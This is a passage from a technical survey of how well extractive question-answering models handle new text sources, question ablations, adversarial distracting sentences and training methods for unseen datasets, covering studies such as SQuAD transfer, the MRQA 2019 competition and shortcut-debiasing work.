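Whether the models became more robust depends on the scale used to measure the drop. Near 100, each further point is harder to gain, so two scores may get closer just because both are near the maximum. Miller and colleagues also used a probit scale, which replaces a score with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. A score of 50 becomes 0 and a score of 84 becomes about 1. On this scale, BiDAF drops by 0.59 between SQuAD and Amazon, BERT by 0.58 and XLNet-123 by 0.57, while the human readers drop by 0.24. The models' drop therefore hardly changed over several years of progress. The line also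 fits better on the probit scale, with an R² of 0.94 for Amazon, which is some reason to prefer the reading that robustness hardly improved.

XLNet is the clear exception to the pattern. It ranked first on SQuAD and on new Wikipedia text but 34th on the New York Times, where its F1 fell by 10.7 points and its exact match by about 40. XLNet-123, a variant that scored only 0.2 points lower on SQuAD, lost 2.2 F1 points. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual characters in the news text, but standardising the characters and punctuation didn't remove the drop. If about 40% of the answers stopped matching exactly and F1 fell by only about 11 points, those answers lost roughly a quarter of their F1 credit on average. Leaving "King" out of "King Charles III" would lower an answer's F1 by a similar amount. XLNet may therefore have found the right place in the text but misjudged where the answer began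 or ended.

Some models sit above the line because they were trained on more than SQuAD. Miller and colleagues tested five entries from the MRQA competition, which were trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. The best, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD, 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon. SpanBERT had almost the same SQuAD score but scored about three points lower on Reddit and Amazon. The other four entries had a smaller advantage, or none, over SQuAD-trained models of similar strength, so extra datasets don't reliably help. Even Delphi scored more than four points below the human readers on both Reddit and Amazon.

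### Do Reddit and Amazon have a harder mix of questions?

Models might do worse on reviews because reviews prompt more questions of some difficult kind. Miller and colleagues tested this by reweighting. They sorted the SQuAD development questions into categories and computed each model's F1 in every category. They then predicted the model's score on a new set from that set's mix of categories:

predicted F1 = Σ (share of category c in the new set) × (the model's F1 on category c in SQuAD)

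Suppose half of SQuAD's answers are places and half are noun phrases, and a model scores 75 on places and 100 on noun phrases. Its overall score is 87.5. If a new set has 70% places and 30% noun phrases, the predicted score is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 100 = 82.5, and the change in mix explains a drop of 5 points. Any further drop must come from lower scores within the categories.

They tried three ways of sorting the questions, all from the original SQuAD study. The first was by type of answer, such as a person, a number or an adjective phrase. New York Times answers include more people, and Amazon answers include more adjective phrases. Differences in answer type predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, but the actual loss was 14.0. The second was by syntactic divergence, which measures how much the structure of the question differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. It predicted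 a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit.

For the third, Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each set by hand according to the reasoning they require. A question could have more than one label.

| Share of questions (%) | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Synonyms | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
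| Several sentences | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| World knowledge to link different wordings | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Ambiguous | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Reweighting by these categories explained almost none of the drop in scores. In the table, questions that need several sentences are as common in the New York Times set as in the Amazon set, yet models lost 3.8 points on the first and 17.4 on the second. Questions that need world knowledge can't explain the whole 14-point drop on Reddit either. Their share more than doubles on both Reddit and Amazon, but on Reddit it rises by only 12 percentage points, so models would have to score over 100 points worse on these questions than on the rest, which is impossible.

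The hand labels are weak evidence, because 8.3% of 192 questions is only 16, too few to measure a model's F1 in that category precisely. Still, all three analyses agree, and reweighting by the number of words or sentences in a passage didn't explain the drops either. The losses therefore occur mostly within categories, so models do worse on the same type of question when it is about a Reddit post than when it is about an encyclopedia article. Spelling, slang, loose structure or unfamiliar vocabulary could be responsible, but the categories don't cover them. Models lost proportionally less on questions to which all the workers had given the same answer, which narrows down the possible causes a little.

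Reviews and posts may also be harder for models that have trained on them. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, split each of the four sets into training and test portions and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, separately on each source. It scored 61.4 F1 on the New York Times, 55.6 on Wikipedia, 50.1 on Reddit and 45.9 on Amazon. The scores are low because each model had only about 3,100 training questions. But Reddit and Amazon still score lowest when the training and test questions come from the same source, so the drop that Miller and colleagues measured probably reflects harder text as well as unfamiliar text. These two effects are difficult to separate completely because DistilBERT's initial training, like BERT's, contained far more edited prose than product reviews.

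### What the procedure keeps constant

Changing the text inevitably changes the questions somewhat, because people ask different things about a blender than about a battle. The reweighting analysis suggests that these differences in the questions have only a small effect. The new test sets therefore give much cleaner evidence about the effect of the text than any pair of columns in a transfer table.

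The same care limits what the results can show about other causes. In all four sets, as in SQuAD, the question writers could see the paragraph as they wrote, so a model that relies on matching words can still do so on Reddit text. Its good score on news text is therefore not evidence that it understands the passage.

The procedure also kept SQuAD's restrictions on questions. The instructions gave workers examples of good and bad questions about a paragraph on Beyoncé. One bad example asks who her other musical influences are; the answer, a list of nine singers, is too long. Another is bad because it has multiple parts, asking both where and when she gave an award. Workers who followed this advice would seldom write summary questions such as "What do we know about X?", whose answers condense or select from a whole passage.

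Questions with several conditions are allowed, but the approved example is an easy one about what kind of award she gave Michael Jackson at the World Music Awards in 2006. A single sentence of the paragraph contains the recipient, the event, the year and the answer, so a model never has to check different conditions in different places. Because SQuAD and the four new sets share these features, comparing results on them shows almost nothing about how a model handles unfamiliar types of question. A model could score as well on Amazon reviews as on SQuAD and still fail when a user asks for a summary of what reviewers disliked.

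### Language models and changed text

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) included the four sets in a much larger comparison of over 350 models with up to 175 billion parameters. Some were language models not trained on SQuAD, whose prompts contained the question and passage, sometimes with a few solved examples. On new Wikipedia text, every model scored close to its SQuAD score. This extends Miller and colleagues' finding to kinds of model that did not exist when they collected the questions.

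In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) kept the questions from six datasets, including SQuAD, but replaced the passages with earlier or later versions from Wikipedia's revision histories. They used only versions that still contained the answer and measured how similar each was to the version in a model's training data. They tested eight open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, leaving out questions that a model could answer without the passage.

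Models' accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training version. For SQuAD with unanswerable questions, it fell by an average of about 8 percentage points for every 0.1 drop in similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For HotpotQA, it fell by about 2 points. On the four datasets where Wu and colleagues also tested people, human accuracy showed no consistent decline. As with the Reddit and Amazon sets, models lost considerable accuracy on changes of text that people handled easily.

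The most dramatic result, on the yes/no dataset BoolQ, needs careful interpretation. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% on the most similar passages but 12.5% on the least similar, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Questions the model could answer without the passage were left out, which removes the cases where its default answer happens to be right. If the model then ignores an unfamiliar passage and gives its default answer, it will nearly always be wrong. That would still be a failure of reading, but a more specific one than a general loss of comprehension. The eight models are also much weaker than the best systems of 2026, whose training data are not public, so nobody outside the companies that built those systems can repeat the measurement on them.

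## Experiments that remove or alter parts of the question and passage

If a model still finds the answer after researchers delete information that a reader would need, it must be using a shortcut. Researchers test for this by removing or scrambling parts of the question, the passage or the training data and measuring how much the score drops. They also add material that should or should not change the answer, and check whether the model responds as a reader would. Sen and Saffari ran five tests of this kind on the BERT models from their transfer table.

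### Shortened questions

In one test, every question was cut to its first half, its first word or nothing. For example, "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who was", "Who" or a blank. The passages and expected answers stayed the same. Each model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, and the scores are F1.

| Part of the question kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
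| All | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| First half | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| None | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |

The SQuAD score more than doubles, to 49.5, when the last remaining word of the question is removed. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to the unanswerable questions. Always abstaining would score 50.1 on this test. A score of 49.5 is therefore about what one would expect from a model that nearly always abstains when the question is blank, so it is not evidence that the model can find answers without a question.

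The first version of SQuAD has no unanswerable questions to inflate its scores. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used it to test QANet, one of the strongest models of the time. QANet scored 79.1 F1 on the normal data. It scored 14.8 when questions were assigned to passages at random, and 4.0 when the questions were kept but the passages were replaced with random words, with the possible answers scattered among them. Unanswerable questions also inflate the scores of language models. When Wu and colleagues gave four small OLMo models the questions without the passages, the models got 2% to 6% right on the first version of SQuAD and 52% to 56% on the version with unanswerable questions.

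The result for Natural Questions is harder to dismiss. The model keeps 68% of its score when it sees only the first word of the question, and removing that word lowers the score by another 18 points, so the model must be using words like "who" or "when". The way Sen and Saffari prepared the dataset probably makes this easier. They used the paragraph that an annotator had chosen because it answers the question, and these paragraphs average only 96 words. If such a paragraph names one or two people, "who" is almost enough to find the answer.

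Sen and Saffari wrote a program that answers questions using fixed rules. It returns the first person in the passage if the question starts with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, almost half of BERT's score, and 30.0 on SQuAD, but only 11.3 on NewsQA. A simpler program that always returned the first person scored 26.7 on SQuAD.

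The SQuAD figures are probably inflated too. Only half of the questions have answers, so a score of 26.7 would require the first person named in the passage to be the correct answer to more than half of those. That is implausible, because so many answers are dates, places or ordinary phrases. Presumably the program returned nothing when a passage contained no person's name, and the scorer counted that as correct for an unanswerable question.

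### Shuffled sentences and wrong labels

Sen and Saffari also put the sentences of each passage in random order. The score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD and from 33.3 to 32.4 on QuAC. It fell by 9 points on Natural Questions, 12 on NewsQA and 20 on TriviaQA. They concluded that a model can answer many questions without understanding how a paragraph is structured.

BERT doesn't seem to need a passage's sentences in order to answer SQuAD questions, but a person might not need that either. Shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so if one sentence names the Norse leader, its position hardly matters. Nobody tested human readers on the shuffled passages, so the result is better evidence about SQuAD's questions than about BERT. It is consistent with the hand labels of Miller and colleagues, in which few SQuAD questions need several sentences. The larger losses on TriviaQA and NewsQA may be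 partly due to passage length. Their passages average over 700 words, and BERT read at most 384 tokens at once, so shuffling can move related sentences into different windows.

In the label-noise test, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage, then tested the models on answerable questions only.

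| Share of wrong labels | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| 10% | 77.1 | 36.6 | 68.1 | 16.4 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| 90% | 32.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The SQuAD model keeps 41% of its score when 90% of its training labels are random, and Sen and Saffari infer that some test questions are trivial to answer. This is the weakest of their arguments, because a tenth of SQuAD's answerable training questions is still more than 8,000 correct examples. The wrong labels are scattered over the passages, so only the correct ones teach the model anything consistent. Talmor and Berant's BERT reached 90% of its usual SQuAD score with at most 15,000 examples, so a model could learn a good deal from 8,000, with or without a shortcut. The score of zero on TriviaQA also may not mean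 that its questions demand more understanding. Sen and Saffari left the unanswerable examples unaltered, and a model that learns little from the others may learn to abstain every time.

### Filler words and negation

Adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" before a question's main verb lowered every model's score, by 2 points on TriviaQA and QuAC and by 6 on SQuAD and Natural Questions. These losses are small, but the change is very slight, and a reader should give the same answer to "Who was the Norse leader" and "Who really was the Norse leader".

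Negating a question should change its answer, but the models Sen and Saffari tested mostly kept giving the original one. Such a model, asked who didn't invent the telescope, will usually name the inventor. Sen and Saffari negated every question and scored the models against the original answers, so a lower score is better. The model trained on Natural Questions scored 68.9 on the negated questions, compared with 73.5 on the normal ones.

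The SQuAD model scored 2.0, which looks like understanding but probably isn't. In SQuAD's training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, perhaps because negating a question was an easy way for workers to write one without an answer. The model has probably learned to abstain when it meets these words. (The 2.0 presumably leaves out the unanswerable questions, since abstaining would earn full credit on them.)

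### Distracting sentences

The transfer experiments showed only a correlation between word overlap and correct answers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already tested the link more directly. They ended the passage with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, and left the question and the original passage unchanged.

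Jia and Liang built the sentence in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changed names, numbers, nouns and adjectives, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a false answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park", and combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. This left up to five sentences per question. The harsher version of the test used whichever sentence hurt the model most, and the milder version used one picked at random.

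| F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions | Original passage | Random sentence added | Most harmful sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader, the most robust model | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Human readers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random sentence gives the fairer comparison, because taking the worst of five attempts also counts people's ordinary slips. With the random sentence, models lost 29 points and people lost 3. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, they answered with words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The added text hardly needed to be grammatical to mislead the models. Ten-word strings of gibberish, chosen by a search that could use words from the question, cut the average score of these four models from 75.6 to 6.7.

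Retraining BiDAF on such sentences raised its score under the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a short list of names.

### Training with unanswerable questions

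SQuAD's unanswerable questions look like a better defence because workers wrote them to resemble the passage closely. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on SQuAD with and without these questions, then added distracting sentences much like Jia and Liang's.

Training on unanswerable questions made RoBERTa more robust to the attack, but only when the model could not abstain. On answerable questions under attack, RoBERTa scored 70.5 without this training and 58.0 with it. The model with the training often abstained instead of choosing the false answer, and on 20.5% of the questions it switched from a correct answer to none. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, its score under attack rose to 75.1. BERT and SpanBERT showed the same pattern, with gains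 of 6 and 7 points over the versions trained without unanswerable questions.

Tran and colleagues then tested the models on five datasets the models had not been trained on. The advantage under attack also appeared on all of them except HotpotQA. The table shows results averaged over the three models, with abstention again ruled out.

| Target dataset | Unaltered, trained without | Unaltered, trained with | Attacked, trained without | Attacked, trained with |
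|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| SearchQA | 27.1 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| Average | 54.5 | 53.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

On average, training on unanswerable questions therefore had no effect on ordinary transfer and gave a 3-point gain under attack. That gain is hard to achieve in practice because it depends on forbidding the model to abstain, which makes sense only if one already knows that the passage contains an answer.

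Tran and colleagues also found that this training teaches models a different shortcut. They added a sentence to the passage that repeated the question almost word for word but put "not" before an adjective, such as "not independent" where the question asked what is left independent. The models trained with unanswerable questions, now allowed to abstain, lost 57 to 61 points, mostly because they switched from a correct answer to "no answer". Tran and colleagues think these models find the sentence most like the question and decide from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. If so, the extra training changed how the models use that sentence, but they still rely on word overlap to find it.

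### Where matching words stops helping

A simple procedure combines the two cues by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picking the phrase of the right type from it. This often works for "who" and "when" questions, and it works on any text that repeats some of the question's wording, which may be why SQuAD-trained models did so well on New York Times articles.

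The procedure has little information to use when no phrase in the passage resembles the question. For example, the only term to match in "What do we know about X?" is the name X, which may occur in every sentence, and "what" hardly narrows down the type of answer.

Questions with several conditions pose a different problem, because a sentence that meets all but one of the conditions can share nearly as many words with the question as the correct sentence does. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences nearly match the question in this way. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. BiDAF had correctly answered John Elway, but it changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the sentence was added.

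Longer questions were more vulnerable. Of the questions that the strongest version of BiDAF still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. Jia and Liang explain that changing one word of a long question leaves many other words that still match. By the same reasoning, each further condition in a question should make a model more likely to choose an answer that meets most of the conditions but not all, although some questions that seem to combine several facts can be answered from one paragraph.

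### Could ignore, or does ignore?

A model that can succeed without part of its input may still use that part when it is there. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, against 91% with both sentences. They took examples that a simple model had got right, probably through cues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. The model trained on both sentences was using the premise, though not always, since it gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes and in 42% for the sixth.

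In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) extended the test to reading comprehension. They took SQuAD questions that a model had answered and swapped in part of another example, so that the question and passage no longer belonged together and the right response became "no answer". Twelve models switched to "no answer" in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases. This refutes the idea that SQuAD models ignore half of their input, but Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out the word-overlap shortcut. A random passage shares few words with the question, so a model that only matches words would abstain too.

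They also point out that a model trained on complete inputs may behave oddly on incomplete ones because it has never seen any. This objection applies to Sen and Saffari's shortened questions, which show that the first word is often enough to find the answer but not how BERT treats a whole question. It doesn't apply to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, because the complete question, the complete passage and the right answer are all still there. Jia and Liang's experiment is therefore the strongest evidence of the group that models rely on matching words.

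### The same tests on language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the removal tests on eight language models, using natural language inference. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = 100 × (altered accuracy − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. Seven of the eight models answer without reasoning first. With all nouns removed, these seven kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, an older dataset, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to mislead strong models. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept similar shares on both datasets, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

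The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had new examples written, some in MNLI's style and some without its known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style examples (50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes the cue words, all seven models tested kept more accuracy on the others. The models therefore use cues when a dataset contains them, but they don't depend on them, since they also scored 93% to 98% on the unaltered examples without cues. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a similar experiment on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Models could still extract the right answer 62% to 90% of the time after the words were shuffled, but almost never after random words replaced them.

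Results from removing the passage have become harder to interpret, because a language model may already know the answer. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence, most likely because they already had the biomedical knowledge. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a test on epidemiology articles, GPT-5-mini gained little from seeing the right article. Yet across the models tested, performance was worse with a wrong article than with no article, so they were evidently reading it. Models that reason may also work towards the right answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models doing this with strategies more sophisticated than relying on a surface cue.

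Models still make errors when passages are altered. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with versions written by Wikipedia editors. BERT and related models lost at most 1.5% of their F1 overall. On 234 questions selected because the edits had misled such models, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Some of that loss may be due to the edited passages themselves, since human checkers found that 14% of a related sample no longer supported the answer. Models were more likely to fail when the edits changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where the BERT-type models stayed right and in 34.5% of those where at least one went wrong.

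Distracting text also remains a problem for systems that search for passages before answering. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adding misleading passages lowered accuracy on answerable questions across datasets. Some of those passages conflicted with the correct one, though, so they are harder for a model to handle than Jia and Liang's sentences, which never contradicted the right answer.

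## Comparisons of many systems: which training choices help on unseen datasets

If models learn shortcuts from their training data, training them differently might make them rely less on those shortcuts. Testing this requires comparing many systems, trained in different ways, on the same unseen datasets. The 2019 MRQA competition provided such a comparison, and Awadalla and colleagues made a much larger one in 2022.

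### The 2019 competition

Ten teams entered the competition, which ran from May to August 2019. They were not allowed to use question-answering data beyond the six training datasets. The table lists every system with a published score, including the organisers' two BERT baselines. In-domain F1 is the average over the six training datasets, and out-of-domain F1 is the average over the other twelve.

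| System | Pre-trained model | In-domain F1 | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| FT_XLNet (Harbin) | XLNet | 82.9 | 70.5 |
| HLTC (Hong Kong) | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word (Allen Institute) | BERT | 79.4 | 66.3 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT, larger | 80.2 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train (42Maru and Samsung) | BERT, larger | 76.8 | 62.2 |
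| Organisers' baseline | BERT, larger | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune (Beijing) | BERT | 74.2 | 60.3 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT, smaller | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria) | BERT, smaller | 71.1 | 56.1 |

D-Net won, scoring 10.7 points more than the better baseline. Its lead was 11.5 points on the six datasets with sample questions, which entrants could have used to tune their systems, and 10.0 points on the six hidden datasets. This suggests that such tuning explains little of the lead.

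The improvement was uneven across datasets. On DROP, F1 rose from 43.5 for the baseline to 61.5 for D-Net. On RelationExtraction, where the baseline already scored 84.7, it rose to 89.0. No system reached an F1 of 54 on RACE.

### Where the gains came from

The choice of pre-trained model mattered most. All four top entries used XLNet, which was pre-trained on much more text than BERT. HLTC did little more than fine-tune XLNet with a simple layer for selecting spans, yet it beat the larger BERT baseline by 7.2 points, two-thirds of the winner's lead over that baseline. A more elaborate answer layer did not improve HLTC. HierAtt kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only the layers on top, and it scored 2.4 points below the fine-tuned baseline of the same size.

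Systems that use XLNet can still score differently on the same dataset. Fisch and colleagues report that Baidu's team credited XLNet with an advantage on DROP and RACE, but of two systems that used it, HLTC scored 51.1 on DROP and Delphi scored 58.9.

Apple's team (Longpre, Lu and colleagues, 2019) described its experiments in the most detail, in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*. The team first trained the smaller BERT model on each of the six datasets separately. The model trained on SQuAD had the best average score on the other datasets, while those trained on SearchQA and TriviaQA did poorly on nearly everything except their own data. SearchQA is also the largest dataset. Its long passages break into 657,000 windows, 42% of the total, so combining the datasets without limits would fill much of the mixture with one of the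 least useful sources. The team capped SearchQA's share and marked only one occurrence of each answer instead of up to ten. The cap improved F1 only marginally.

Longpre and colleagues gained more by training on windows that contain no answer, which they handled much as Alberti and colleagues had for Natural Questions. Most entrants discarded these windows in training, although they make up 47% of the total. At test time, Longpre and colleagues removed the option to abstain and took the most probable span from any window. The same combination helped in Tran and colleagues' experiments with distracting sentences.

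Their explanation is that probabilities add up to one within each window. In a window with nothing relevant, one vaguely plausible phrase can get almost all of the probability, while the right answer shares the probability in its own window with several good competitors. Training on such empty windows lets the model assign that probability elsewhere. With 512-token windows, the smaller XLNet's F1 on the six sample datasets rose from 59.6 to 61.2. With 200-token windows, it rose from 52.1 to 59.7. This second gain is less certain because the paper prints the same exact-match score, 43.78, for both in-domain and out-of-domain questions in the lower row. BERT gained less than a point at either length.

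Longpre and colleagues also paraphrased questions and passages by translating them into German and back, a technique that had improved scores on SQuAD. They tried twelve mixtures of original and paraphrased text. The best raised the in-domain average from 82.1 to 82.6, but all twelve lowered the out-of-domain average, from 68.1 to between 65.5 and 67.5. Paraphrasing the training examples evidently didn't add the kind of variety found in new datasets.

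Two teams trained their models on other tasks alongside reading comprehension. Adding natural language inference improved CLER, which also used a mixture-of-experts layer, by 0.7 points, while Baidu's team saw no improvement in its best model. Every team that combined several trained models by adding up their scores saw a modest gain. D-Net combined XLNet with ERNIE 2.0 and finished 1.7 points ahead of Delphi, which used XLNet alone.

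| Change | Tested on | Effect on out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT instead of smaller | 12 datasets | +3.3 |
| XLNet instead of larger BERT (HLTC) | 12 datasets | +7.2 |
| Windows without answers, smaller XLNet, 512 tokens | 6 datasets | +1.5 |
| The same, smaller BERT | 6 datasets | +0.6 |
| Paraphrased training text, larger XLNet | 6 datasets | −0.5 to −2.5 |
| Natural language inference as an extra task (CLER) | 6 datasets | +0.7 |
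| Adversarial training, smaller BERT | 12 datasets | +1.9 |
| Adversarial training, larger BERT | 12 datasets | +0.4 |

These effects come from different systems, so they can't be added together. Some comparisons between teams also reflect small differences in code and settings.

### Hiding the dataset from the model

Adversarial training is the only method in the table designed specifically for unseen datasets. If the vectors a model produces for a question show which dataset it came from, the model can learn separate patterns for each dataset, and none of these may suit a new one. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, therefore trained BERT to produce vectors that don't identify the source dataset.

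They added a second network, the domain discriminator, which receives BERT's vector for the opening marker and predicts which of the six training datasets the example belongs to. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to name the right dataset. BERT learns to answer the question and, at the same time, to make the discriminator's prediction as uncertain as possible:

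BERT's loss = answer loss + λ × KL(U ‖ P)

P is the discriminator's prediction and U gives each dataset a probability of 1/6. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from U. If the discriminator gives SQuAD a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02, the divergence is

(1/6) × ln(0.167 / 0.9) + (5/6) × ln(0.167 / 0.02) ≈ 1.49

If the discriminator gives all six datasets the same probability, the divergence is 0. Lee and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.01, so even a confident discriminator adds only about 0.015 to the loss.

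With the smaller BERT, the adversarial model averaged 56.2 F1 on the six sample datasets, compared with 54.6 for the baseline. The largest gains were on DuoRC (53.3 to 57.9) and TextbookQA, a set of school science questions (52.0 to 55.7). Average exact match rose only from 43.9 to 44.1. Over all twelve datasets, average F1 rose by 1.9 points, with improvements on nine. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the baseline scores that Lee and colleagues list match those of the organisers' own BERT, whereas the adversarial model ran on a different code library.

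The gain nearly vanished with the larger BERT, possibly because a stronger model already represents different datasets more similarly. The method is also limited because it removes differences only among the six training datasets, and a seventh may not resemble them.

### Giving less weight to examples with shortcuts

In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) built four limited models to find shortcuts in the training data. One is given only the question word, one is given only the passage sentence most similar to the question, one is given no question, and the fourth is a small, simplified version of BiDAF. If a limited model can answer a training example, the example probably contains a shortcut.

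| Share of examples answered (%) | By the most similar sentence alone | By at least one limited model | By all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.9 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 41.6 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| Natural Questions | 51.0 | 64.8 | 23.2 |
| NewsQA | 11.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |

Discarding every example with a shortcut would therefore remove most of the training data. Wu and colleagues instead lowered the weight of some examples. For limited model k, let bₖ be the probability it gives to the right answer, or 0 if it chooses a wrong one. Let sₖ be 1 minus the ratio of its exact-match score to that of a full model. The weight of an example is then

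weight = 1 − min over k of (sₖ × bₖ)

Suppose a limited model scores 30 on a dataset where the full model scores 60, so sₖ is 0.5. If the limited model gives the right answer to a training example a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.4. If the other three models' products are higher, the example gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 1. If any of the four models gets the example wrong, that model's product is 0 and the example keeps its full weight. As a result, the method leaves nearly all of SQuAD unchanged and mainly affects Natural Questions.

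The results follow that pattern. Wu and colleagues tested on six unseen datasets and scored by exact match. The better of the method's two versions raised the score of a BERT model trained on Natural Questions from 34.0 to 36.4 and of one trained on TriviaQA from 25.9 to 26.7. For a model trained on NewsQA, which has few shortcuts, the method changed the score by at most half a point. A model trained on five datasets together gained 1.3 points. For a model trained on Natural Questions, an earlier method that targeted only word overlap raised the score on unseen datasets by 0.3 points but lowered it on Natural Questions itself by 5.3.

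Part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with shortcuts. The method also trains BERT to reproduce the probabilities of a previously trained model, whereas ordinary training uses only the marked answer. When Wu and colleagues trained the version that changes example weights on the marked answers instead, its out-of-domain score fell by 1.95 points, more than its entire gain of 1.72. All of these effects are small compared with that of more varied data. With no special method, a model trained on five datasets scored 44.1 on the unseen ones, compared with 34.0 for a model trained on Natural Questions alone, though the five-dataset model also had more training examples.

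Removing a shortcut can help only where the shortcut fails. The method gained almost nothing on RelationExtraction, where a model limited to the sentence most similar to the question answers 57.6% of questions correctly.

### Effective robustness

In the competition, the systems that scored best on unseen datasets also scored best on the training datasets, so it is unclear whether any of them coped better with unfamiliar data or were simply better at answering questions. Effective robustness separates the two. It is the difference between a model's out-of-domain score and the score expected from its in-domain score.

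The competition's own results provide an example. A straight line fitted to the eleven systems in the first table gives

expected out-of-domain F1 = 1.313 × in-domain F1 − 38.1

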